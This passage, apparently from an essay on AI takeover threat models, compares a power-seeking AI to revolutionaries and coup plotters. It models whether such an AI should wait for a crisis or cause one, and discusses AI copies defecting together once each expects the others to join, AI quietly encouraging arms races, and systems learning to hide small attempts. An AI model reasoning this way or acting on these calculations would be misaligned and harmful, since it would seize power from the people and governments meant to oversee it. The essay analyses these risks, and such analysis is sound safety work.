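Signing a petition is also much less risky than disobeying an army order, and the experiments didn't test any choice as risky as disobedience. If Kuran is right that private discontent alone cannot start a revolution, an AI might change a million private opinions without causing any public protest.

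Persuasion might be more useful once a crisis had begun, when many people are looking for someone to follow. But that would not give the AI a reason to cause a crisis rather than wait for one. If persuasion raised its chance of success during a crisis from 20 to 30 percent, both options would become 50 percent more valuable. Causing a crisis would still be the better choice only if it worked more than 9 or 29 percent of the time.

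The experiments could also understate how persuasive AI can be, because newer models may be more persuasive and people may talk to an AI every day for years, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. But the researchers paid their participants, who typically spent 14 minutes on a policy conversation, and few people would spend that long talking politics with a stranger. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) points out that AI campaigners can only persuade people who are willing to engage with them, and that using such campaigners may damage trust in the organizations behind them.

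### Where an AI differs from a revolutionary

Revolutionaries need crowds because they don't control the state. An AI might not need them, so a coup may be the better comparison. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's coup of September 1973 as a comparison. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote that March, up from 36 percent in 1970, but this didn't help him when the armed forces turned against him. Still, Chile had severe inflation and large strikes that year, so the case doesn't show that plotters can succeed without a crisis.

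The plotters might also be human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a takeover is easier if AIs help willing people who already have substantial power, and that this danger would therefore probably come earlier than a takeover by AI alone. Such people could supply the authority and contacts that an AI lacked, and their position would give them a better chance of surviving a failed attempt than a guerrilla band had.

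An AI might not need a crisis if it already does the state's work. Christiano describes a version of his story with no open catastrophe, in which governments automate their armies, police and offices until leaders give an order and nothing happens. In Skocpol's theory, the army stops obeying after years of foreign pressure and blocked reform. In Christiano's story, leaders could also lose control, but without debt, defeat or protest. Governments decide how much authority to hand to machines, so they could prevent this, though they would give up some economic and military strength.

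A power-seeking AI in a world full of AI systems might care more about the other systems than about public opinion. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares the situation to a human revolt or coup. The systems all behave well while each expects the others to stop it, but none is afraid to act once each expects the others to join. A war could cause that shift by making it harder for people to notice and correct odd behaviour. He adds that good behaviour is less stable when the systems could win easily, since a few defectors would be enough to show the rest that a takeover was under way. He presents all this as plausible rather than very likely.

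In threshold models, a riot can grow one person at a time because people's thresholds for joining vary. Copies of the same AI model would probably have almost the same threshold, so they might all ignore a shock that would set off part of a human crowd, then all respond to a slightly larger one. People who had seen the systems behave well through several small crises could wrongly expect them to behave well in a big one.

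AI may also make crises more common. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very fast progress would raise the risk of a major war. For example, new weapons might destroy a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or one country might see that a rival would soon be far stronger. If this raised the rate of crises in the calculation from one every ten years to one every two, an AI would have little reason to cause one itself. Waiting would give a 6.7 percent chance of success to an AI that expected to last a year, and 13.3 percent to one that expected to last four. Causing a crisis would be the better choice only if the attempt to cause it worked more than 33 percent of the time for the first AI, or 67 percent for the second.

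The difference between waiting for a crisis and causing one is also less clear in such a world. Hobbhahn notes that a misaligned AI would have an incentive to encourage the race between companies and countries. Its advice might make a crisis slightly more likely without amounting to a plot, and investigators would have trouble telling that advice from the opinions of the many people who also favour racing.

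Crises can also make people more careful, as the colour revolutions made neighbouring rulers more careful. Governments that had seen one AI system misbehave in an emergency might restrict the others. If half of all crises led people to disconnect AI systems in time, waiting would be worth half as much, 0.9 percent for an AI with one year and 2.9 percent for an AI with four.

Christiano is less confident that warnings would come. He writes that if companies are good at correcting small failures, there may be no medium-sized failures to alarm governments before a large one. He adds in his talk that companies will be tempted to train systems on each failure as an example of what not to do. A system trained that way might learn to behave well, or it might learn that small attempts get caught and only a very large one is worth making.
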